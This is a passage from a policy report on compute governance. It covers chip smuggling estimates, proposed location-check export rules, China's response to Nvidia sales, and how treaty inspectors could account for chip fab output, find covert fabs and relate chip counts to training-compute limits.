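The waiver matters most for non-compliant accelerators. The Commerce Department could suspend the requirement if it burdened American competitiveness too heavily and if other export powers had failed to deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips without the feature. For example, if Huawei sold enough unverified chips abroad, American companies might be allowed to sell their own chips without the feature.

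Congress has not yet passed the act, but on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed to attach it to the defence bill. Eastland reports that the negotiators made few changes and that the act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The act would have American companies monitor chips in places like Malaysia to keep the chips from ending up in China. It does not offer China better chips in return for accepting checks. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same package, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, with or without a location check.

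### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China, one from the export side and one from the Chinese market. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000,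 which implies that only about 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 remained after the reduction.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sold. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, but one dealer's annual sales could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Epoch AI then added an allowance for companies that arranged their own smuggling. This method gave a median of 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the export estimate.

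The two medians are close, but this is weaker support than it seems because each has a very wide range and some of the same cases appear in both. The detection rate is a particular problem because 130,000 deliveries would imply a true total of 1.3 million if 10% were detected, but only about 160,000 if 80% were. Epoch AI says the evidence can't settle which is closer.

Earlier estimates are similar. The research newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period, but its model started from a CNAS estimate for 2024 that also inspired Epoch AI's dealer calculation, so the three estimates are not independent.

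### What would a location check have caught?

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million of them arrived. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs.

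Location checks suit cases like these because the chips had a declared destination. Smuggled chips that should have been in a Malaysian data centre would have responded too slowly or not at all. A cloud company could explain a few unresponsive chips as failures or spares, but it could not explain 50,000 that way. The exporter could also have paused deliveries while it investigated. This could have prevented a lot of smuggling in the Supermicro case, since prosecutors say the scheme grew over time.

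Somebody would still have to investigate, because a missing reply doesn't show where the chip went. Avellar describes the export-control agency BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and recommends that exporters and private auditors do part of the work.

Nvidia's current tool would have missed many of the smuggled chips because its cryptographic check doesn't work on the Hopper generation. Epoch AI estimates that Hoppers were about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 and about half of those smuggled in 2025.

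A location check also can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips abroad. The chips stay in Malaysia and respond to the check on time, while the customer uses them over the internet. Epoch AI leaves remote use out of its estimate because most of it was legal. In November 2026, the United States barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the ban could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 each, that is more than a million of Nvidia's B300 chips, so remote use may well be larger than smuggling.

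Location checks also would not have stopped Huawei from obtaining TSMC dies and foreign memory for its own accelerators, because those parts had no key for responding to a server.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia accepts software that reports on a chip but rejects any function that would let an outsider control the chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them too.

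The company's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, follows the same principle. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs describes it as open-source software that customers install and manage themselves and that can't switch a chip off. When it came out, Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to use it.

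The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly opposed compulsory tracking, calling the act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

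Nvidia then made the tool a condition of doing business for some customers. By November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. At the end of that month, Nvidia extended the requirement to other foreign neoclouds and said it would inspect customers' sites after delivery.

### China's response

China objected to location checks before any law required them. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip designed to stay within US export limits. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed.

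Epoch AI estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025. Washington relaxed that restriction in July, but sales did not recover. Chinese officials discouraged leading technology companies from using the H20 and in some cases banned it, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in its third quarter, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

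China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, which Asianet Newsable also presents as a steady collapse. The share fell because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew faster than its Chinese revenue, which rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion over those years.

The H200 was a clearer test of what Beijing would accept. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell this chip, almost six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. They included buyer screening, testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap of half the volume shipped to American customers, but not a built-in location check.

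Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chip. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) quotes a manager at a Chinese cloud company as saying that training the country's leading models still relied on Nvidia hardware. But the Chinese government had already barred technology companies and state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips. In July 2026, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

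By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the previous quarter.

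These figures are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 costs. The quarter's revenue therefore can't account for most of the Hong Kong stock, and Kessler had seen hardly any shipments before that quarter.

If the stockpile is near that size, Beijing has given up a lot of computing power. An H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as an H100, so 600,000 H200s equal about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated 2026 output.

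### What does a buyer lose by refusing?

A government might have a choice between a better foreign chip, whose location another state can check, and a weaker domestic chip that no outsider can check. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at roughly $20,000. The Huawei price is an assumption because there is no authoritative figure. The table shows what a billion dollars would buy at these prices.

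| | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 4-bit arithmetic per dollar | 0.34 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second) | 0.10 TFLOPS |
| Total 4-bit arithmetic | 337 million TFLOPS | 100 million TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes a second | 0.2 gigabytes a second |
| Total memory bandwidth | 200,000 terabytes a second | 200,000 terabytes a second |

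The cost of refusing the foreign chip therefore depends on the work. The domestic system would cost about 3.4 times as much for processing long prompts, which is limited by arithmetic speed, but about the same for generating answers, which is limited by memory bandwidth.

Most buyers do both kinds of work. Let *s* be the share of an all-Nvidia budget that would go on work limited by arithmetic. The same work on Ascend chips would cost

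3.4*s* + (1 − *s*)

times as much. That is about 1.5 times the Nvidia budget if *s* is 20%, 2.2 times if it is 50% and 2.9 times if it is 80%.

These results depend heavily on Huawei's price. The 950DT would have to sell for less than $6,000 to match the B300 on arithmetic. At $30,000, it would no longer match the B300 on memory, and the same bandwidth would cost 50% more than with Nvidia. Nvidia's more mature software would probably widen the gap. The comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic, but many training runs need higher precision, so the ratio for training could be quite different.

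Grey-market prices suggest Chinese companies would pay a lot to avoid the domestic option. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, a buyer would pay nearly three times as much per unit of 8-bit arithmetic as with a 950DT at the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes. Either Nvidia's software is worth a great deal to these companies, or they can't get enough 950DTs at $20,000.

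A company that pays such prices would probably accept a location check in exchange for a legal B300. But its government can block the purchase, as Beijing did with most of the H200s, and may consider a domestic chip industry worth the extra cost.

### Do location checks push states towards their own chips?

Critics of built-in checks argue that they make foreign governments distrust American chips and buy domestic ones. The 2025 summons is their best evidence, because the regulator cited the tracking proposals. Chinese authorities also reportedly told state bodies to avoid Nvidia hardware for security reasons.

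The usual reply is that China was already committed to self-sufficiency, and its treatment of the H20 and H200 supports this. Beijing restricted both chips even though neither had to carry a location check. CNA cites a July 2026 report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, while favouring Chinese processors for inference, or running them. Chinese chips are weakest at training. Officials who mainly feared a hidden backdoor would have little reason to allow these chips for training the country's most valuable models. Their choice looks more like industrial policy, although security may still be the deciding concern for military and government buyers.

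Officials also discussed requiring each H200 purchase to come with a set ratio of Chinese chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Some American officials had argued for the sales because they expected the H200 to take demand away from Huawei and slow its development, a view that Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes as behind the change of policy. Compulsory bundling would have weakened that argument, because more H200 sales would have meant more orders for Huawei.

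Both arguments also overstate the role of demand, at least for now. Huawei already can't make enough accelerators for its Chinese customers, mainly because it is short of memory. If location checks drove more buyers to Huawei, it would gain revenue and perhaps investment, but it could build few extra chips in the next year or two. The effect could be larger later in the decade, once Chinese factories make more memory.

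The Chinese government has never blocked an American chip with a compulsory location check while admitting a similar one without it, which is what a proper test would need.

The condition should work better on states that have no accelerators of their own. A cloud company in Malaysia that refuses Nvidia's tool can't easily turn to Huawei, which plans no large exports. If Huawei began exporting in volume, such companies would have an alternative, and the Commerce Department would have grounds to use its waiver to let American companies drop the feature.

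## Can inspectors account for every chip a factory makes, and could a factory be hidden?

A state that builds its own accelerators doesn't depend on a foreign seller, so no seller can make it include a verification feature. Inspectors would have to count its chips where it makes them. They would also have to look for undeclared factories, because even a perfect count at the declared ones would miss chips made elsewhere.

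### Counting chips from the fab onwards

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory that lists the owner of every AI chip. Inspectors would start at the fab, for example with continuous video of the key machines. Every wafer, and later every die cut from it, would then have a recorded holder, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Once a chip reached its final owner, its identity number would go into the directory, and inspectors would later check random chips in data centres against the entries.

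Shavit expected counting chips at the fab to be fairly straightforward, because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nm or below in 2023. More companies can cut and package wafers, so chips are easier to lose track of at that stage. In the Sophgo case, for example, TSMC knew how many dies it had made and who had ordered them, but nobody tracked the nearly three million that went from Sophgo to Huawei. Under Shavit's rule, Sophgo would have had to account for them.

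*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a register of chip factories and their main suppliers. Inspectors would visit each factory and use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that its capacity matches its declaration and that it isn't making or shipping anything unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart also suggest tracking machines, cleanroom parts and raw materials, but they are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

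They rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year and the tracking of materials and parts as moderately feasible within one to three years. A high rating means only that they know of no major technical obstacle. They assume strong political will, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into treaty language. Its Article VI covers logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), testing, packaging and assembly, and tracks each chip until it is running in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body approves the monitoring. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could also cap annual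 production to keep any member from building enough capacity to leave the treaty and race ahead.

The halting rule gives a fab's owner a reason to cooperate, because it would lose production by keeping inspectors out. However, each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could use its veto to keep a Chinese fab closed, and China could block a finding that one of its fabs is poorly monitored.

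Someone also has to verify that a halted fab has stopped production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring, which should work if the whole plant closes. But the draft treaty halts only AI chip production, and the same machines could keep making phone chips. The fab would then look much the same from outside, so inspectors would still have to go in.

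Inside the fab, inspectors would need to distinguish accelerators from other chips. Scher and colleagues consider this easy, because AI chips have a lot of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But HBM is no longer a reliable sign, because Huawei's 950PR, which makes up about half of the company's estimated output for 2026, uses slower memory. So inspectors would have to examine the circuits on the die.

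### The balance, and why yield is its weak point

Accounting at a declared fab works like a stock check in a warehouse. Everything that goes in has to come out or still be there:

wafers × dies per wafer = good dies + scrapped dies + dies still in production.

Inspectors can keep counting after the dies leave the fab. The good dies go into packages, which either work or fail, and each working chip is in storage, in a data centre or destroyed. If the numbers before and after any step don't add up, some dies or chips are missing or somebody has made a mistake.

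Wafers are fairly easy to count, since they are large and move through the fab in carriers. The layout fixes the number of dies on each wafer. The yield is much harder to check, because good and bad dies look and weigh the same.

Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with 143 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. It declares a yield of 45%, but the true yield is 50%.

| Per month | Declared | Actual | Difference |
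|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| All dies | 2,860,000 | 2,860,000 | 0 |
| Good dies | 1,287,000 | 1,430,000 | 143,000 more |
| Scrapped dies | 1,573,000 | 1,430,000 | 143,000 fewer |
| Two-die chips the good dies could fill | 643,500 | 715,000 | 71,500 more |

The five-point error hides enough dies for 71,500 chips a month. If 80% of packages work, that comes to about 690,000 working accelerators a year, or 340,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 40% of Huawei's estimated output in 2026. To hide as many good dies by under-reporting wafers, the fab would have to conceal about 2,200 a month, or 11% of the total.

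An error of this size could arise without elaborate fraud. Under the yield formula used earlier, yield rises from 45% to 50% when defects fall from 0.20 to 0.17 per square centimetre. Fabs work constantly to reduce defects, so an honest declaration could be out of date within months.

The definition of a "good" die is also flexible, since a die with a faulty arithmetic unit can still work in a slower chip. A fab could declare such dies scrap and then use them.

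### How scrap, memory and packages narrow the gap

The simplest remedy is to count the scrap. A fab that declares a 45% yield has to show inspectors 1,573,000 bad dies a month. If its true yield is 50%, it has only 1,430,000, so about one in eleven of the dies it presents as scrap would have to be a substitute. Inspectors who examined 50 dies at random would have a better than 99% chance of picking at least one substitute. They would still have to recognise it, which is easier if each die carries a mark showing its wafer and position.

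Testing the scrap is harder, because the fab could set its pass mark so high that usable dies fail. Inspectors would need to understand the test, which reveals a lot about the design, so the owner would probably object.

Supervised destruction avoids this problem. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus AI chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. If inspectors applied the same rule to individual dies, they wouldn't need to know the yield. Every die would either go on to packaging under their control or be crushed in front of them, so a fab that understated its yield would only destroy its own good dies.

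The rule has to cover whole wafers too, because fabs discard some during processing and use others for experiments. If a fab wrote off 2% of its 20,000 wafers and another plant finished them, those 400 wafers would supply enough good dies for about 13,000 packages a month. SMIC's wafer bridge is a concern because inspectors who checked only one of the two fabs it connects would not see what happened to wafers that crossed to the other.

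Memory provides a separate check. If each of the 71,500 chips hidden every month in the example took four HBM stacks, they would need 286,000 stacks a month, or 3.4 million a year. That is well above the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. Without hidden memory, most of the hidden dies couldn't become fast accelerators.

Inspectors could misjudge memory yields too, though. About a quarter of CXMT's HBM output was expected to be usable. If the true share were 30%, the company would have about 400,000 more stacks a year than inspectors thought, enough for 100,000 packages. The hidden logic dies could fill 858,000 packages, so checking the memory would still cut the number that could be made secretly by almost nine-tenths.

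This check doesn't work for chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory. Phones and laptops use so much of that memory that inspectors could hardly trace the part that goes into accelerators. They would have to rely on the count of logic dies and on what they saw at the packaging plant.

Packaging plants have fewer items to count, but each is worth more to a cheat. To make 1.5 million working accelerators at an 80% success rate, Huawei would have to start about 1.9 million packages, and 375,000 would fail. If the plant reported that rate but the true one were 85%, about 94,000 of the supposed failures would be finished chips, complete with memory. Inspectors could number each package before assembly and watch the plant destroy the failures. A few hundred thousand large packages a year is manageable compared with 1.6 million scrapped dies a month.

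These checks work best together, because a cheat would have to falsify several companies' accounts consistently. They also require inspectors to have nearly continuous access to some of a country's most secretive factories.

### Where the nuclear comparison works and where it fails

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts for uranium and plutonium. States report how much they have and where it is. Inspectors count and weigh containers and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to check that nobody has touched the material. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency has more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals in place.

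*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the agency's standard safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to do so but never carried them out. This is encouraging for declared fabs, although a study of known cases can't include a diversion that nobody discovered.

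Chips are in some ways harder to account for than uranium. Uranium emits radiation that a detector can pick up, and an inspector can measure how enriched a sample is. A logic die emits no such radiation, and an inspector has to connect it to a tester and run the right program to find out whether it works. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for traces of undeclared material, but dust from a line making AI accelerators would be hard to distinguish from dust from any other advanced chip line.

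Chips are also much easier than missiles to carry out of a factory, so exit checks alone would not be enough at a fab. When the United States and the Soviet Union monitored missile plants in each other's territory, 30 people lived near each plant and checked its exits without going inside. They needed to inspect only objects large enough to hold a banned missile. The 143,000 hidden dies in the example would weigh about 100 kilograms and take up about 44 litres. Without protective packing, they would fit in a large suitcase.

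Other differences help the inspectors. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, whereas much nuclear material is powder or liquid that inspectors have to measure. A cheat also needs far more than a few chips, so an inspection system for chips can tolerate small errors.

The most important lesson from nuclear verification is that the IAEA repeatedly missed secret facilities. It had originally designed its safeguards around facilities that states declared. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of them mainly from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

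Stricter agreements, called Additional Protocols, now let the agency inspect almost any location in a country. An AI agreement would need a similar power, because a government can dismiss a rival's intelligence report as a fabrication. If a suspected building were a fab, an inspection could quickly confirm it, since nobody could remove a production line overnight. But under the draft treaty, the executive council approves such inspections and makes its proactive decisions by consensus, so a council member suspected of hiding a fab may be able to block the inspection.

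### What could reveal a secret fab?

A fab leaves more traces than most factories. Scher and Thiergart propose that intelligence agencies look for unregistered fabs using satellite images, informants and financial records. They think it would be very difficult to build a whole chip supply chain in secret, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. Shavit proposes looking for new fabs through the companies that make lithography machines.

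| Sign | What inspectors might see | Why it could be ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | A large building with a cleanroom and its own utility plant | Other high-tech factories look similar |
| Tool purchases | Scanners or etching machines going to an unknown buyer | A declared fab may have ordered them |
| Servicing | Orders for lasers, optics and other parts that wear out | Declared machines need the same parts |
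| Power | A steady load, day and night | Many factories run continuously |
| Ultrapure water | A large treatment plant and a lot of waste water | Display and drug factories also purify water |
| Gases and chemicals | Regular deliveries of etching gases and light-sensitive resist | Ordinary chip fabs use them too |
| Specialised staff | Experienced process engineers leaving their usual employers | They may simply have changed jobs |

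Any of these signs could have an innocent explanation, so inspectors would look for several in one place. They could also ask the state to explain them. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought the mineral barite to shield radiation-therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. A state that has to declare its purchases of chipmaking tools and parts could be caught in the same kind of contradiction.

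Signs of a secret production line would be much clearer in a country without a chip industry. Iran has no advanced fab, so it would attract suspicion if it bought an immersion scanner. China already has hundreds of scanners, a large workforce and regular deliveries of every material a secret line would need, so one more line would change these totals very little.

China's recent history gives mixed evidence on whether a factory could be hidden. Analysts at SemiAnalysis noticed the cleanroom that the unlisted start-up Pengjin was building, so outsiders can find at least some construction. But the prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which filled almost a whole factory floor, existed for most of 2025 before Reuters reported it. Foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier.

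### How small could a secret fab be?

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that covert fabs can't make frontier AI chips today, because such a fab would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true in the coming years. They accept that the argument weakens if an agreement must prevent violations that need less computing power, but they don't estimate how small a working fab could be.

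Even a small secret line could make many chips. Under the assumptions used earlier, one immersion scanner can complete about 2,300 wafers a month at 7 nm. A secret line that processed only 1,000 wafers a month would make about 300,000 chips like the Ascend 950 in a year, or 150,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes the illustrative defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre and that a fifth of packages fail.

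A new line would probably have many more defects. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the same wafers would give about 93,000 chips, and at one defect, about 13,000. The line would also need at least one of every other machine in the process, and a single breakdown could stop it. Without regular help from toolmakers, the staff might take years to reach a good yield. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is therefore stronger as a claim about know-how than about the size of the building.

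Power use might not reveal such a line. If each wafer took 2,000 kilowatt-hours, an illustrative round number, making 1,000 wafers a month would need an average of 2.7 megawatts. A small fab is likely to be inefficient, but even three times as much would be only about 8 megawatts. Running the chips would take far more power. At roughly a kilowatt each, the 150,000 H100-equivalents from a good year would need 150 megawatts.

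This complicates another argument by Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect covert fabs to stay larger and easier to detect than the hidden data centres that inspectors have to find. They are probably right about complexity, but the data centres could be easier to find if judged by power use alone. The state could still spread its chips over many small sites, though, while a production line would be hard to divide.

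### A small line on an older node

Koopmanschap and Barten's claim concerns frontier chips, but a state could also violate an agreement with a larger number of slower ones. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, was made on a 12 nm process. It does 16-bit arithmetic at about an eighth of the H100's speed, yet OpenAI trained GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, on V100s.

The V100's die is 815 mm², so about 63 fit on a wafer. An older process is easier to run, so suppose it has only 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A line processing 1,000 wafers a month would then make about 270,000 such chips a year after packaging losses. They would equal only 34,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the 7 nm line's output, and would use roughly three times as much power for the same arithmetic.

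The hidden line would also need memory. The V100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the state would have to hide some HBM as well or redesign the chip for slower memory.

An older node makes the fab easier to build, but the finished chips are harder to hide because they need more power and space. The main danger may be a declared factory that makes car or industrial chips and uses a few of its wafers for accelerators. Its building, water supply and staff would all have a legitimate purpose. The draft treaty partly addresses this, because it covers factories that could make AI chips and counts everything at 28 nm or finer as advanced. Inspectors would therefore have many more factories to visit than the two dozen or so in Shavit's count.

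### Tools moved from a declared fab

A state that already has suitable machines could move some of them to a secret site and avoid a new purchase, which is one of the clearest signs of a secret fab. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, so one missing machine would be at most about 0.3% of the total.

Machines in regular use are hard to remove unnoticed, because service engineers visit them and the fab's output would fall. Spare machines are harder to track, because they need no servicing in storage and their absence wouldn't reduce production. CXMT and YMTC reportedly have enough spare DUV machines for three years of expansion. Inspectors would need a list of these machines, with serial numbers, before an agreement began. If some had already disappeared, the machine manufacturers' sales records would be the best way to find out.

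Scher and colleagues' draft requires the council's consensus for any sale or transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even within one country. China would therefore need American approval to transfer a scanner from one Chinese company to another. The draft is stricter about tools than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones.

However, the draft doesn't restrict transfers between treaty members of equipment for making other advanced chips. The same DUV scanner can print both accelerators and car chips. If a buyer could avoid the restrictions by declaring that it makes only car chips, the treaty would have the same problem that American officials have with listed and unlisted fabs. The draft leaves the detailed definitions to an annex, and they would have to cover every machine that can print a useful logic die, whatever its owner says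 it is for.

### A state that makes its own tools

If a state makes its own scanners, foreign sales records no longer show how many it has. The Chinese company Aishengna is now delivering its first immersion scanners. Even at half the speed assumed earlier, one of these scanners could complete about 14,000 wafers a year, slightly more than the secret 7 nm line in the example would need.

Inspectors can still get some information from foreign suppliers, because Chinese scanners reportedly use critical parts from Japan and lenses from Germany. The number of lenses delivered would limit how many machines Aishengna could have built. Inspectors will lose that check as Chinese-made parts replace the imported ones.

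Inspectors could instead count the tools at the toolmaker's own factory. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for this. As Baker describes it, the IAEA would continuously monitor the sites where Iran made centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and stored spares. Iran also had to report a wide range of nuclear-related imports and get them approved.

Similar monitoring of Chinese scanners would be easiest to start now, while one company makes only a few a year and every machine has a known first customer. If an agreement came ten years from now, inspectors might have to work out where hundreds of machines were using the records of the state they were inspecting.

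## How many unverified chips would be enough to break an agreement?

Any count of chips will miss some, so an agreement has to tolerate a certain number of unverified ones. That number depends on what the agreement forbids. Proposals with a numerical limit usually cap training, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to produce one model. The loosest published limit is a thousand times the strictest.

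### From operations to chips

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits on training compute in four proposals from 2025. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10²⁷.

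An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on paper. A real training run gets only part of that speed, so suppose that it gets 40%. The time that *N* H100-equivalents need is then

time in seconds = training limit ÷ (*N* × 10¹⁵ × 0.4).

With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a state would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. With 100,000, it would reach 10²⁷ in about 290 days. The table gives the numbers for a one-year run. Its last column uses the earlier example of dies the size of the Ascend 950's, with a fifth of packages failing.

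| Training limit | Proposal | H100-equivalents needed | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | about 80 | about 6 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | about 790 | about 62 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | about 79,000 | about 6,200 |

A state with poor software might get only 20% of its chips' rated speed and need twice as many. If it trained in 8-bit arithmetic, it might need half as many. It could also train for three years instead of one, which would take a third as many chips, though the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

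Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a computing cluster. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ operations a second, the rated speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above 10²⁰, or 100,000 H100s. At 40% of its rated speed, a cluster just under Aguirre's cap would reach his training limit in about 290 days, while one just under Miotti and colleagues' cap would take almost eight years to reach their training limit. A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents would violate their speed cap about four years before it could violate their training limit.

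The draft treaty has the lowest thresholds. It would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but it could reach the treaty's separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, the further training of an existing model, in six months. One wafer of Ascend 950 dies makes about 32 chips before packaging losses, which is equivalent to 16 H100s. Inspectors would therefore have to detect a single missing wafer to be sure that nobody had a secret cluster of that size.

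Violating such a low limit wouldn't by itself give a state a dangerous model. A run of 10²⁴ operations is about a thousandth of what 100,000 H100s, roughly the scale of the largest systems, could do in ten months. The strict limit leaves a margin of safety, but enforcing it requires inspectors to find much smaller violations.

### What a small production line would add

The secret line in the earlier example, which processes 1,000 wafers a month, would make about 16,000 H100-equivalents a month, or 12,800 after packaging losses. One month's chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days. If each month's chips were added to the same training run as they arrived, the run would reach 10²⁷ operations about a year after the first delivery. In practice the run would take longer, because engineers would have to keep rebuilding the cluster around new chips.

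This production line would run short of memory before it ran short of wafers. At four stacks of high-bandwidth memory per package, it would need about 1.5 million stacks a year, three-quarters of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. A state would find it very hard to divert that much memory secretly. But reaching 10²⁵ operations in a year would take only about 8,000 stacks, or 0.4% of CXMT's expected output. Memory accounting could therefore help a lot in detecting violations of the loosest limit, but very little with stricter ones.

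### Who owns the existing chips?

A state could also break a training limit with chips it already has. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's worldwide count of 20.2 million chips, about 4.5 million of which Epoch AI did not trace to a particular company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

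They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Nobody could realistically hide a cluster that size, because it would draw about 1,000 megawatts. Still, a million H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁷ operations in 29 days, so even a tenth of the missing chips could break the loosest limit within a year.

Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but their unit is probably H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, known smuggling allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself. That implies China bought or made roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1.12 million. A count of physical chips should be much higher, since CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025. If the unit is H100-equivalents,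 the 1.12 million probably leaves out most smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at another 660,000.

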